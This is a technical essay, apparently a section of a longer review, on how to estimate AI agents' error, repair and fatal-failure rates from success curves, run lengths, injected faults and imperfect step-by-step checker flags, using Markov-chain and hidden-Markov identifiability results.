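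Milletarì and Kundu's results on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks, suggest the same. They compared a version of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training. Average success rates before training were between 46% and 64% in the five business areas, yet both versions failed every attempt at 35 of the 507 tasks. The paper's method for estimating the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts needs at least 20 runs, so chance failures on tasks of average difficulty can't explain this.

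The share of the variance in outcomes that lies between tasks is a useful summary. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes calculating it from five runs of each task. For ten-step runs, it would be zero for the running agent on identical tasks and 61% for the mixture. In LiveClawBench, which has 17 models and 134 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the variance lies between model-task pairs. Differences between models account for part of this, but the tasks' difficulty ratings and subject areas predicted failure much better than the model's identity did. A recoverable chain would therefore probably fit pooled data like these better than a geometric one, even if the agents never repaired an error.

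Consistent outcomes are not a sign of recovery either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores an agent higher if repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome. The non-recovering agent would score better on this measure, because its two runs agree on 92% of tasks, compared with 79% for the running agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates tasks that an agent always, sometimes and never solves. This is more informative here, because a large group of tasks that the agent never solves points to heterogeneity.

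Ignoring differences between tasks also distorts forecasts of repeated success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits one chain to all runs and assumes that repeated trials are independent and identically distributed. For the mixture, this would give a 53% chance that five ten-step runs of the same task all succeed, but the true chance is 73% because successes concentrate on the easy tasks.

Evidence of state dependence within a task is scarcer. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. With the model and task held fixed, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard path if the previous call had done so. They regard this as support for a causal effect. The analysis addresses how errors lead to more errors, but not how often agents repair them.

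It is less clear how much runs of the same task differ from the start. Wang and colleagues examined 88 failed runs of multi-agent systems and located the original fault at a median of 18% of the way through, which would fit a bad early plan. But they did not examine successful runs, so their result doesn't show that bad early plans are rarer in successful runs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a model's internal activations after one to ten turns and found little difference between successful and failed runs of the same task. The classifiers' average score for ranking failed runs above successful ones was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B, where 0.5 is chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that many runs are bad from the start, because a linear classifier might not detect a bad plan.

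## What run lengths and injected errors add

An agent that never repairs an error takes exactly N steps whenever it finishes N units of work. The agent in the running example sometimes finishes after making and repairing an error, so some of its successful runs take longer. Evaluators can therefore use step counts, which most logs already contain, to detect recovery that pass/fail results don't show. They can also start some runs in a known error and compare them with runs that start clean. Neither method requires labeling individual steps.

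### The number of steps in successful runs

Suppose a task has one unit, and the agent continues until it finishes the unit or fails permanently. As on the work-indexed curve, an agent that repairs an error must then retry the unit.

- It finishes in one step if it makes no error, with probability 1 − q = 0.97.
- It can't finish in two steps, because an error on step 1 leaves only step 2 for the repair.
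- It finishes in three steps if it errs, repairs the error at once and then completes the unit, with probability qr(1 − q) = 0.03 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.0073.
- It finishes in four steps if the error also stays open for one step, with probability q(1 − r − b)r(1 − q) = 0.0073 × 0.70 = 0.0051.

The first probability gives q = 0.03. Dividing the second, 0.007275 before rounding, by q(1 − q) = 0.0291 gives r = 0.25. The ratio of the last two probabilities is 1 − r − b = 0.70, so b = 0.05. This calculation determines all three rates if q and r are above zero. If either is zero, every successful run takes one step and the lengths contain no information about b.

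The same method works for longer tasks if the evaluator knows exactly how many units they require. With 20 units, the chance of finishing in 20 steps is 0.97²⁰ = 0.544. The chance of finishing in 22 is 20 × 0.544 × qr = 0.082, and the chance of finishing in 23 is 0.7 times that. Longer tasks produce more errors per run, so the evaluator needs fewer runs. In 10,000 runs of the one-unit task, about 73 finish in three steps and 51 in four. In only 1,000 runs of the 20-unit task, about 82 finish in 22 steps and 57 in 23.

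Those counts are too small to estimate b well on their own. With 10,000 one-unit runs, the estimate of b from the three shares has a standard error of about 0.11, twice b. Using every run length and the overall success rate reduces the standard error to about 0.007.

The evaluator also has to count the failed runs, because successful runs alone determine only r + b and the product qr. An agent with q = 0.05, r = 0.15 and b = 0.15 has the same r + b and qr as the agent in the running example. On one-unit tasks, 97.5% of each agent's successful runs take one step, but this agent fails 2.6% of the time, five times as often as the one in the running example.

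A step count can show that an agent left the direct path and came back, but not that it made an error, because agents also take extra steps to double-check their work or look around. Suppose an agent errs on only 0.5% of its clean steps and never repairs an error. On another 2.5% it starts a harmless detour, such as rereading a file it has already understood. At each step, an error has a 30% chance of ending in failure, and a detour has a 30% chance of ending in a return to the task. This agent finishes in three steps with probability 0.025 × 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.0073 and in four with 0.7 times that probability. It matches the agent in the running example at every run length and has the same failure times, although it errs a sixth as often.

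How much this matters depends on the task. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) built table-processing workflows in which detours are impossible. In their main workflows, only one call is correct at any point, and the tools reject all others. A rejected call counts toward the call limit but changes nothing else, so every call beyond the required number is an error. On workflows of 16 required calls, an untuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 22.8 calls when it saw the contents of every table and 16.1 when it saw only the tables needed for the next call. Two rejected calls in 20 runs would give the 16.1 average.

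Ordinary software work is much noisier. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, a controlled study from 2026, gave an agent the same task on the same code ten times. The run that used the most input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest. Token counts don't measure steps directly, but the number of files the agent read varied even more.

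The results in *cua-speedrun* (2026) look steadier. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 desktop tasks averaged 5.86 batches of actions per task and varied by only 0.06 between runs. But an average over 50 tasks can hide large differences on single tasks, and the agent can make and repair an error within a batch of several actions without adding to the count.

### Starting a run in a known error

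Suppose the evaluator puts the agent into the error state and lets it continue. The run fails on the next step with probability b, so the share of runs that survive that step is 1 − b. If this share is 0.95, b is 0.05. The survival curve fixes qb at 0.0015 and q + r + b at 0.33, so q = 0.0015/0.05 = 0.03 and r = 0.33 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.25. With 1,000 such runs, the standard error of b is about 0.007. Within one standard error, b ranges from 0.043 to 0.057, which puts q between 0.026 and 0.035 and r between 0.247 and 0.252.

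Most experiments record only whether the agent finishes the task. That is still useful. From a clean start, the agent finishes M remaining units with probability p^M. From an error it must first repair the error, so the probability is ρp^M, where ρ is the repair probability. The ratio of the two success rates is therefore ρ, whatever M is. Once the evaluator knows p from the work-indexed curve, q follows:

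q = (1 − p)/(1 − pρ) = 0.00513/0.17094 = 0.03.

The lengths of the injected runs show how fast the agent repairs errors, which the ratio doesn't because it determines only r/b. A run that starts in error with one unit left finishes in two steps with probability r(1 − q) = 0.2425, and in three steps with 0.7 times that probability. Nearly a quarter of the runs now provide direct evidence about r, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 when the evaluator waits for errors to occur.

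*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring this ratio. It ran each of 12 business workflows in pairs with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was a lost acknowledgement. For example, a payment goes through but the agent gets an error message instead of a confirmation, so trying again may charge the customer twice. Across 2,880 pairs with two small Llama models, 83.5% of the normal runs and 39.0% of the faulted runs succeeded, a ratio of 46.7%. No faulted run succeeded when its paired normal run had failed.

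The ratio depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and a simple retry rule. Among pairs whose normal run succeeded, the agents recovered in 78.4% of cases if the fault came before the operation had any effect and in 21.5% if it came after. On four workflows where the fault could interrupt a half-finished operation, they never recovered. When the servers ignored duplicate requests, recovery after a lost acknowledgement rose to 97.2%. The repair probability here describes the agent, its tools and its retry rule together, so an estimate for one type of fault is a poor guide to another.

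Each run in *UndoBench* contains one fault, but the chain assumes that the agent repairs its second error as readily as its first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of software systems by Vogel and colleagues in which a fault's effect changed from one failure to the next.

### When an injected error can stand in for a natural one

The calculation above works only if the injected error has the same r and b as the agent's own errors. Many injected errors are probably too simple for that. In GUI-Reflection, a training set with deliberately inserted mistakes, an estimated 71.2% of the errors were faulty actions such as clicks in the wrong place. Hu, Li and colleagues' *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, which introduces the CUA-Recovery benchmark, traced only 19.1% of 619 failed runs to faulty actions and 57.3% to errors of planning and perception, such as taking records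 from the wrong year. The median error took 17 steps to become visible.

However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. Hu and colleagues define the cause of a failure as the earliest action that the agent did not undo, so their definition excludes every error the agent repaired. If agents repair wrong clicks easily, wrong clicks will be rare among the causes of failure even if they are common among errors.

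The agent must also have a fair chance to notice an injected error. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that after an injected fault, later tool calls may show the agent the correct information, show it too late, or never show it. Two runs with the same fault and outcome can therefore test different things. An agent that never sees evidence of an error has little chance of repairing it, however good it is at recovery.

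The measured recovery rate depends on how many steps remain after the error, because repair takes time. An agent with r = 0.25 and b = 0.05 repairs an error within k steps with probability ρ(1 − 0.7^k), which is 43% for two steps, 69% for five and 81% for ten. An evaluator who injects errors five steps before the limit would measure 69% instead of the true ρ of 83%.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar effect in real agents. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. One test was FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. With 70 turns, the trained model solved 72.4% of the puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, and the base model solved 61.6%. With about a quarter as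 many turns, the trained model solved 28.7% and the base model 30.3%.

An injected fault may also never reach the agent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), software placed between agents and their tools was supposed to cause faults in 450 runs, but 55 received none. Leaving those 55 out increased the measured drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. They can't serve as a control group, because 29 of them made no tool call and the 55 also scored lower when there were no faults. Injecting the error at a fixed point that every run has reached avoids this problem.

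**Identical natural errors.** Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on errors that occurred naturally. They collected 191 partial runs that ended in a faulty tool call, 91 from the trained model and 100 from the base model, and had both models take one more action from each. The trained model corrected the error in 41.4% of cases (79) and the base model in 27.2% (52). Since both faced the same errors with the same history, a difference in their errors can't explain the gap. These percentages estimate r for this mix of errors. They don't estimate b, because one action doesn't show whether an uncorrected error will become fatal.

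With injected errors, the trained model also finished more often, at 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% on a programming task. Zhu and colleagues made the FrozenLake errors by taking random moves that lengthened the path to the goal. For the programming task, a smaller model damaged the code until it passed fewer tests. They call both methods proxies for real errors.

In ordinary states, the trained model was no better, with its next action being the better one in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states. Training therefore seems to have raised r without lowering q, which a success curve alone could not have shown.

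### Selection in natural recovery rates

The simplest way to measure recovery is to let agents work normally and count how many of their errors they repair. Comparing agents by this figure can be misleading, because each agent is tested on its own errors. Suppose an agent repairs 90% of its easy errors, such as a mistyped file name, and 10% of its hard ones, such as a misunderstood instruction. In 1,000 steps it makes 20 easy errors and 10 hard ones, and it repairs 18 + 1 = 19 of the 30, or 63%. A second agent is equally good at repair but makes only the 10 hard errors. Its recovery rate is 10%, although it is the better agent because it makes fewer errors.

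*GTAGym* (2026) tests six models on 150 tasks in a video game and counts a model's first error as recovered if the model gets back on course within ten decisions. The models recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7%), with rates from 21.6% for Kimi to 65.7% for Astra. Astra may be better at repairing errors, or its errors may be easier to repair, and these rates are consistent with either explanation.

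Nie and colleagues' untuned 27-billion-parameter model had at least one rejected call in all 20 runs when it saw every table, and it completed 16 of them, a recovery rate of 80%. When it saw only the relevant tables, it had rejected calls in two runs and completed both, a recovery rate of 100%. After fine-tuning on the workflows, it had no rejected calls, so there was no recovery rate to calculate. Even the two rates that can be calculated cover different errors, made with different numbers of calls left.

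To remove these differences, Nie and colleagues gave every run the same error at the same point. They used two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained with every table visible and the other with only the relevant tables. Each of 50 workflows began with four correct calls and then one rejected call, after which the model had 27 calls left for the 12 remaining operations. They tested each version under both table views.

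| Training view | Test view | Completed after the error | Average calls after the error | Completed without an injected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tables | All tables | 50 of 50 | 12.0 | 50 of 50 |
| All tables | Relevant tables | 50 of 50 | 12.0 | 50 of 50 |
| Relevant tables | All tables | 0 of 50 | 27.0 | 0 of 50 |
| Relevant tables | Relevant tables | 49 of 50 | 12.3 | 49 of 50 |

The first error and the remaining budget can't explain the failures in the third row, because both were the same in every row. The failures also aren't evidence of poor recovery, since the same version completed nothing without the injected error. The ratio of success rates with and without the injected error is 1 in the other three rows and undefined in the third. This comparison is approximate because the runs without an injected error started from scratch rather than after four correct calls. The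 error was also mild, because a rejected call does no damage and the model only has to choose a correct one next.

Selection can also affect the measured speed of repair. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) averages time to recovery over successful recoveries only. In the three-state chain this does not bias the average, because repaired and fatal errors both stay open for 1/(r + b) = 3.3 steps on average. But the inverse of that average is r + b, so an evaluator who took it for r would get 0.30 instead of 0.25. If some errors are harder to repair than others, the average leaves out many of the slowest cases.

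### Benchmarks built from failed runs

Several benchmarks start agents from the state a failed run left behind. The errors in these states are natural, but mostly hard ones. The first agent in the example above fails to repair 2 easy errors and 9 hard ones per 1,000 steps. If it tries those 11 again, it will repair 2 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.7 of them on average, or 25%, compared with 63% of all its errors.

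*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the agent company Letta, describes a benchmark of this type. Letta collected failed attempts by the small model gpt-4o-mini at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, then had other models continue from the files and history left behind. These models scored 11.2% on average, compared with 26.3% when starting fresh on the full set of tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place on fresh starts to third on recovery, while GPT-5 rose to first despite scoring only 20.2% on fresh starts.

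All the models inherited errors from the same source, so the ranking doesn't depend on which model made which errors. But the ratio of the two averages, 0.43, is not a repair probability, because the recovery test used only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed, and these were probably harder than average. Fresh starts on the same tasks would be a fairer baseline.

Letta also varied how much the new model inherited. Inheriting only the changed files lowered scores considerably, a summary of the earlier actions lowered them further, and the full history gave the worst results. An agent therefore has to recover from the record of earlier actions as well as from the changed files, and an injection that changes only a file would miss the effect of that record.

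Some failed runs may also be beyond repair before anyone takes over. After 100 steps, 36% of the running agent's runs have failed for good and 6% have an open error. Only those with an open error can still recover, and they make up 14% of these runs. Since the agent repairs 83% of its errors, restarting all of these runs with a large budget would repair only about 12% of them.

Hu and colleagues avoid this by going back to the step that caused the failure. They restarted agents at that step or 5 to 25 steps later, from 2,250 states in all, and gave them up to 100 more steps without mentioning the error. GPT 5.5 did best, completing the task from 25.5% of states in at least one of three attempts. From the causal step itself, it completed 20.1%, so a single attempt succeeds between 7% and 20% of the time, depending on how many of the three attempts succeed in those states. Noticing the error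 helped little. Averaged over the six agents, runs that recognised a problem succeeded 15.6% of the time and the others 12.2%.

GPT 5.5's results stayed between 18.9% and 25.5% at all six restart points. If r and b were constant, we would expect roughly flat results like these, because an old error would be as easy to repair as a new one. But the evidence is weak, because fewer failed runs qualified at the later points and the states there came from different runs.

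**Agreement about the best recovery.** Some evaluations restart a failed run several times with different recovery strategies, such as retrying or checking the last result, and record which strategy works best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the winners alone are not enough to determine whether recovery works at all, even when repeated tests pick the same winner.

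Suppose two equally costly strategies succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In one trial of each, the first strategy wins with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and otherwise they tie. If they instead succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, the first wins with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, as before.

The match holds for any number of trials. If we swap successes and failures in the results of the first pair of strategies, then swap the strategies' names, the success probabilities become 0.2 and 0.1. The difference between the two strategies' results stays the same in every trial, so the winner does too. The identified set contains exactly these two pairs, and knowing the average success rate, 0.85 or 0.15, is enough to tell which pair is correct.

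Xu and colleagues found the problem when they ran three GPT-5.6 models 864 times from 12 failed Terminal-Bench runs, using three recovery strategies. With one trial per strategy, Luna, one of the models, had the same set of winning strategies in 85.4% of repeated comparisons, but in every one of those cases all three strategies had failed and tied at zero. The winning strategies succeeded in only 1.4% of new trials. Many runs failed for reasons unrelated to repair, since the model didn't follow the test's protocol in 487 of the 864.

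## What step-by-step error labels add

A label on each step records directly whether the run was in error, which the evaluator would otherwise have to infer from outcomes, run lengths and injected errors. If the labels are correct, the evaluator can estimate all three rates by counting. If some labels are wrong, counting can be off by a factor of three, but the evaluator can often correct the estimates using the pattern of labels over consecutive steps.

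### Counting with perfect labels

Suppose someone reads three short logs and marks the state at the start of each run and after every step as C (clean), E (error) or F (failed). The logs are made up and contain more errors than the running example.

| Run | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | C C C E E C C C C C C |
| 2 | C C C C E E E F |
| 3 | C E C C C C C E E C C |

Each rate is the number of times a move happened, divided by the number of times it could have happened. Of the 27 steps in the three runs, 19 began in the clean state and 4 of those ended in error, so the estimate of q is 4/19 ≈ 0.21. The other 8 steps began in the error state. Three of them ended in a repair and one in failure, so the estimates are r = 3/8 and b = 1/8. The final C of runs 1 and 3 doesn't count as a visit, because no step followed it.

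Dividing the 4 errors by all 27 steps gives 0.15, which underestimates the error rate because an agent already in error can't enter the error state again. The share of steps that began in error, 8/27, is a different quantity because it also depends on how long errors last.

Budget limits do not bias the counts, because a budget ends a run regardless of what the next step would have been. But when a supervisor halts the agent just before it deletes a file, the failure goes uncounted and the estimate of b is too low.

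Even with perfect labels, estimating b takes many runs. The agent in the running example takes 220 steps on average to fail. About 200 of these begin clean and 20 begin in error, and only one of the 20 ends in failure. To estimate a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, an evaluator needs about 3,200 clean steps for q and 300 error steps for r, which is 15 or 16 runs to failure for either rate. The same precision for b requires 1,900 error steps, or 95 runs and about 21,000 labelled steps.

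### Flags that are sometimes wrong

In practice, the labels often come from a checker, such as a second model that reads each step and either flags it or doesn't. Suppose the checker flags 5% of clean steps (the false-alarm rate f) and 60% of steps in the error state (the detection rate d). To keep the algebra short, let b = 0 for now, so no error is fatal and the run moves between the clean and error states indefinitely.

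After a while the share of time in error settles at a constant π. Moves into error must then balance moves out of it, so (1 − π)q = πr, and

π = q/(q + r) = 0.03/0.28 = 0.107.

A chain whose state probabilities no longer change is called stationary. The share of steps with a flag is

m = f + (d − f)π = 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.107 = 0.109.

The checker rarely flags any given clean step, but clean steps are so common that 41% of its flags are false alarms.

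Suppose the evaluator ignores labeling mistakes and counts flags as errors. A flag follows 8.6% of silent steps, and a silent step follows 70% of flags, so the evaluator would report q = 0.086 and r = 0.70. Both are nearly three times too high, because a missed error looks like a quick repair followed by a new error, and a false alarm looks like an error that the agent repaired at once.

No analysis of pairs of consecutive flags would reveal the mistake either, because an agent with q = 0.086 and r = 0.70 and a checker that never erred would produce exactly the same distribution of pairs. In a stationary chain, that distribution has only two free numbers, the share of steps flagged and the chance of two flags in a row, which are too few to determine the four unknowns.

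### What three consecutive flags determine

The two agents differ in how long the effect of a flag lasts. In the running example, a step in error is followed by another with probability 1 − r, and a clean step is followed by a step in error with probability q. The difference, λ = 1 − r − q = 0.72, measures how much the current state affects the next one. Each further step multiplies the effect by λ.

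The covariance of two flags measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. For flags one step apart and two steps apart, the covariances are

- c₁ = (d − f)² π(1 − π) λ = 0.0208
- c₂ = (d − f)² π(1 − π) λ² = 0.0150

The ratio c₂/c₁ is λ = 0.72, whatever the checker's accuracy. The agent with q = 0.086 and r = 0.70 has the same c₁, but its λ is 0.21 and its c₂ is only 0.0045.

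The remaining number is the third moment t. Subtract m from each of three consecutive flags, counting a flag as 1 and silence as 0, multiply the three results and average the products over many steps. Once we know the state at the middle step, the flags before and after it are independent of each other, and each depends on the middle state through a factor of λ. The average therefore contains λ², and the two-state chain supplies the rest:

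t = (d − f)³ π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) λ² = 0.00648.

Four measured numbers now determine the four unknowns:

1. c₂/c₁ = 0.72 = 1 − q − r, so q + r = 0.28.
2. c₁²/c₂ = 0.0289, which equals (d − f)² π(1 − π).
3. t/c₂ = 0.432, which equals (d − f)(1 − 2π).
4. Because (1 − 2π)² + 4π(1 − π) is always 1, squaring the result of step 3 and adding four times the result of step 2 leaves (d − f)² = 0.3025. So d − f is 0.55.
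5. Then 1 − 2π = 0.432/0.55, which gives π = 0.107. It follows that f = 0.109 − 0.55 × 0.107 = 0.05 and d = 0.60.
6. Finally q = 0.107 × 0.28 = 0.03, and r = 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25.

In step 4, d − f could also be −0.55, which gives the same solution with the names of the two states swapped, so the checker flags 60% of steps in the "clean" state. An evaluator who trusts the checker to flag errors more often than clean steps can rule out this solution.

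When the grader is imperfect, a lower error rate and a more lenient grader could produce the same success curve, so the curve can't distinguish them. The curve contains one result per run, whereas step-by-step error flags show how results at different steps of the same run are correlated.

An evaluator who already knows the checker's two rates, d and f, perhaps from injected errors, needs only pairs of flags, because m then gives π and c₁ gives λ. But the rates must be accurate. An evaluator who knew that d was 0.60 but wrongly assumed that f was zero would estimate q as 0.11 from the same pairs, which is worse than the 0.086 from counting flags as errors.

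The method fails if the checker flags clean steps and error steps equally often. Its flags are then random and unrelated to the agent's errors, so d − f, c₁, c₂ and t are all zero.

The covariances are also zero if q + r = 1, even with a good checker. The chance of being in error on the next step is then the same from either state, so the states at different steps are independent. For example, if q = 0.25 and r = 0.75, a checker that flags 5% of correct steps and 60% of steps in error has an 18.75% chance of flagging each step, independently of the others. A checker with rates of 10% and 45% has the same 18.75% chance, so the two can't be distinguished from their flags, however many consecutive steps are observed. The method also fails if q or r is zero, because a stationary run then stays in one state.

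When q + r is near 1, c₂ is very small, so an evaluator would need very many steps to measure it. Duan and colleagues report a median repair time of two steps, which suggests that λ is far enough from zero to avoid this problem on desktop tasks.

**Persistent false alarms.** The derivation assumes that the checker's mistakes at different steps are independent given the states. This is doubtful for a checker that reads the whole log, since a misunderstanding at step 5 is likely to affect its verdict at step 6. In the worst case, the agent never errs, and the checker alternates between a normal mode, in which it flags 5% of steps, and a suspicious mode, in which it flags 60%. If it enters the suspicious mode with probability 0.03 per step and leaves it with probability 0.25, the flags have exactly the distribution derived above. The calculation would then recover both probabilities correctly,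 but they would be the checker's rates of switching modes, not the agent's error and recovery rates. Comparing a sample of flags with a careful human reading would reveal this.

### General theorems

In a hidden Markov model, an observer sees only signals whose probabilities depend on the state of a Markov chain. The three-flag calculation is a special case of results for these models that cover any number of states and any kind of signal, such as a suspicion score between 0 and 100.

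Many of these results rest on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-dimensional tables. *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows how to apply it to hidden-state models by grouping the observations into three collections that are independent once we know the relevant hidden states. In a run, these can be the flags before a given step, the flag at that step and the flags after it.

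The identifiability results for hidden Markov models are generic, meaning that the parameter values at which identification fails form a set of measure zero. A value picked at random from a continuous range would almost never be one of them. For the two-state agent, the exceptions are d = f, q + r = 1, q = 0 and r = 0.

Allman and colleagues also warn against judging identifiability by counting parameters. They describe an example by Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes/no answers. The model has 14 parameters, fewer than the 15 free probabilities of the answers, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same answers. Likewise, having four equations for four unknowns would not have proved identifiability if the equations could not be solved.

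Later theorems replace "almost never" with explicit conditions. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that three consecutive observations from a stationary chain are enough, up to the names of the states, if

- the evaluator knows the number of states,
- the transition matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, and
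- the signal distributions of the states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

With two states and yes/no flags, full rank means q + r is not 1, and linear independence means f and d differ. The theorem does not assume any shape for the signal distributions. Gassiat and colleagues point out that this is possible because the steps are dependent. If each step's state were independent of the last, the observer would see only a blend of the distributions and couldn't separate them without further information.

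A yes/no flag cannot meet the third condition when there are three states. It has only one free probability, so the flag rate of one state is always a weighted sum of the rates of the other two. A checker for three states would need at least three possible verdicts, such as "fine", "doubtful" and "broken".

Alexandrovich, Holzmann and Leister (2014), in *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov models*, showed that the states' observation distributions need only be distinct. For K states, their theorem requires 2K + 1 consecutive observations, which is five for two states and seven for three. It also requires a full-rank transition matrix and an ergodic chain, meaning one that can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. A yes/no flag is then enough for three states if its rate differs in each. The paper also proves that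 the distribution of the whole sequence determines the number of states, whereas failure times alone do not.

The hidden states must still have distinct flag distributions. Suppose an agent makes two kinds of error, wrong beliefs and broken files, with the same recovery rate and flag rate. Alexandrovich and colleagues show that a model with two such error states reduces to one with a single error state, so no sequence of flags, however long, would show how often each kind occurs.

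### Why fatal errors call for many runs

The analysis so far assumes that b = 0. When b is above zero, a run that fails stays failed, so the chain is no longer ergodic and its only stationary state is failure. An evaluator who applied the three-flag method to a very long run would mostly average flags from after the failure, which carry no information about q or r.

The proof by Gassiat and colleagues needs every state to have a positive probability, which is not among the conditions they list. The running example meets the listed conditions if it has three suitable verdicts, because its transition matrix has full rank. But its failed state is absorbing, so in a stationary chain the clean and error states have probability zero.

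A longer log of one run would not improve the estimate of b, because each run contains at most one failure. Even with perfect labels, a run that fails gives an estimate of 1 divided by its number of error steps. To estimate b, the evaluator needs many fresh runs.

With many runs, the argument works again if we use the verdicts at steps 50, 51 and 52 of every run. At step 50, about 73% of runs are clean, 7% are in error and 20% have failed, so every state has a positive probability. The proof by Gassiat and colleagues uses stationarity only to describe the first of the three steps, and any starting mixture that includes all the states would work as well. The verdicts on these three steps therefore determine q, r, b and the checker's behaviour in each state, up to the names of the states, if the verdict distributions of the three states are linearly independent.

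With a yes/no flag, the evaluator would have to use more steps, and none of the three theorems directly guarantees identifiability. Alexandrovich and colleagues extend theirs to chains that have not reached their stationary distribution, using more observations (11 for two states and 36 for three), but it still requires an ergodic chain. A generic result is not enough either, because the three-state chain has probabilities fixed at zero, such as the chance of going straight from clean to failed, and chains with such zeros have measure zero among all three-state chains.

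### What labelled runs show

Three studies have labelled errors in the logs of real agents and measured how many the agents repaired. The share ranged from none to more than half.

| Study | Runs | What it counts | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | Successful and failed | Errors, each from start to repair | 659 of 1,202 (54.8%) |
| Li and Cai | All runs of one small model | Steps that contain an error | 18.74% |
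| Wang and colleagues | 95 failed runs | Responses to the error that led to failure | 0 of 34 |

Duan and colleagues' labels fit the chain most closely. Their desktop tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. They mark the steps at which an error begins, the agent shows that it has noticed, and the problem is gone. In one web task, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. Failed repair attempts belong to the same error, but an error that returns after a repair counts as a new one. These rules match the chain's moves into and out of the error state.

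The labels still do not give r or b, because the headline figures count errors, not the steps spent in them. These figures estimate the repair probability, and probably understate it, because some errors were still unrepaired when the log ended.

The repair times also show that no single r fits all errors. The median repair took two steps, but the longest took 78. If an agent left the error state with probability 0.30 on every step, a given error would have about a one in a trillion chance of lasting that long. Some errors must be much harder to repair than others, or agents must sometimes get stuck.

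Another result also suggests that r is not constant. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. Some types may also be easy to repair, so an earlier repair may only show that the type is easy, but r would vary under either explanation.

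The task results indicate how well the labels match the hidden states. In the chain, a run with an unrepaired error can't end clean. But agents completed 20.6% of the tasks in runs where they had made at least one labelled error and repaired none, so either some labelled errors were harmless or the grader missed their effects. The labels probably missed some errors too, because agents still failed 40.0% of the tasks when they had repaired every labelled error. However, a repair can also come too late for the agent to finish the task.

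Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, had GPT-5.6 Terra read the logs of the model Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. GPT-5.6 Terra found errors in 83.68% of runs and 19.49% of steps. Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.74% of the erroneous steps. It corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any.

This figure counts steps rather than errors, which probably lowers it. Suppose an agent makes ten errors. It repairs five of them after one step each, and the other five last nine steps each without a repair. The agent has repaired half of its errors, but only 5 of its 50 steps in error led to a repair. If every error had the same r and b, the two measures would agree on average, because each step in error would have the same chance of leading to a repair. However, evidence from desktop tasks indicates that errors differ a great deal.

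It is also unclear which rate the 19.49% is closest to. If the judge marks only new mistakes, the figure is roughly an error rate. If the judge also marks every later step that relies on a mistake, the figure is the share of time spent in error. In the running example without fatal errors, that share is 10.7% when q is 3%. The model is smaller than those in the desktop study and the tasks differ, so the figures might have been very different even with identical definitions.

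Li and Cai average three of the judge's evaluations, which reduces random variation but not consistent mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite several results showing that models locate errors poorly. In one, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of 2,518 runs labelled by people. Finding one particular step is harder than judging whether a given step is wrong, so this doesn't mean that most of the judge's marks are false. But if a judge misses 40% of errors, counting its marks can inflate q and r as much as in the flag example.

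The chance of detection also depends on the kind of error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of injected tool faults that came with an explicit error message, but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value. A single detection rate d would not describe such a checker, so the evaluator would need a separate hidden state for each kind of error.

Wang and colleagues annotated only failed runs of multi-agent systems, using one instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to annotate each of the 95 runs. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the agents responded, usually by retrying or replanning. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

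This doesn't show that r is near zero, because the annotators recorded only the earliest fault in each run whose consequences reached the final failure. As in Hu and colleagues' study, that rule excludes repaired errors. In the running example, it would leave out five of every six errors on average.

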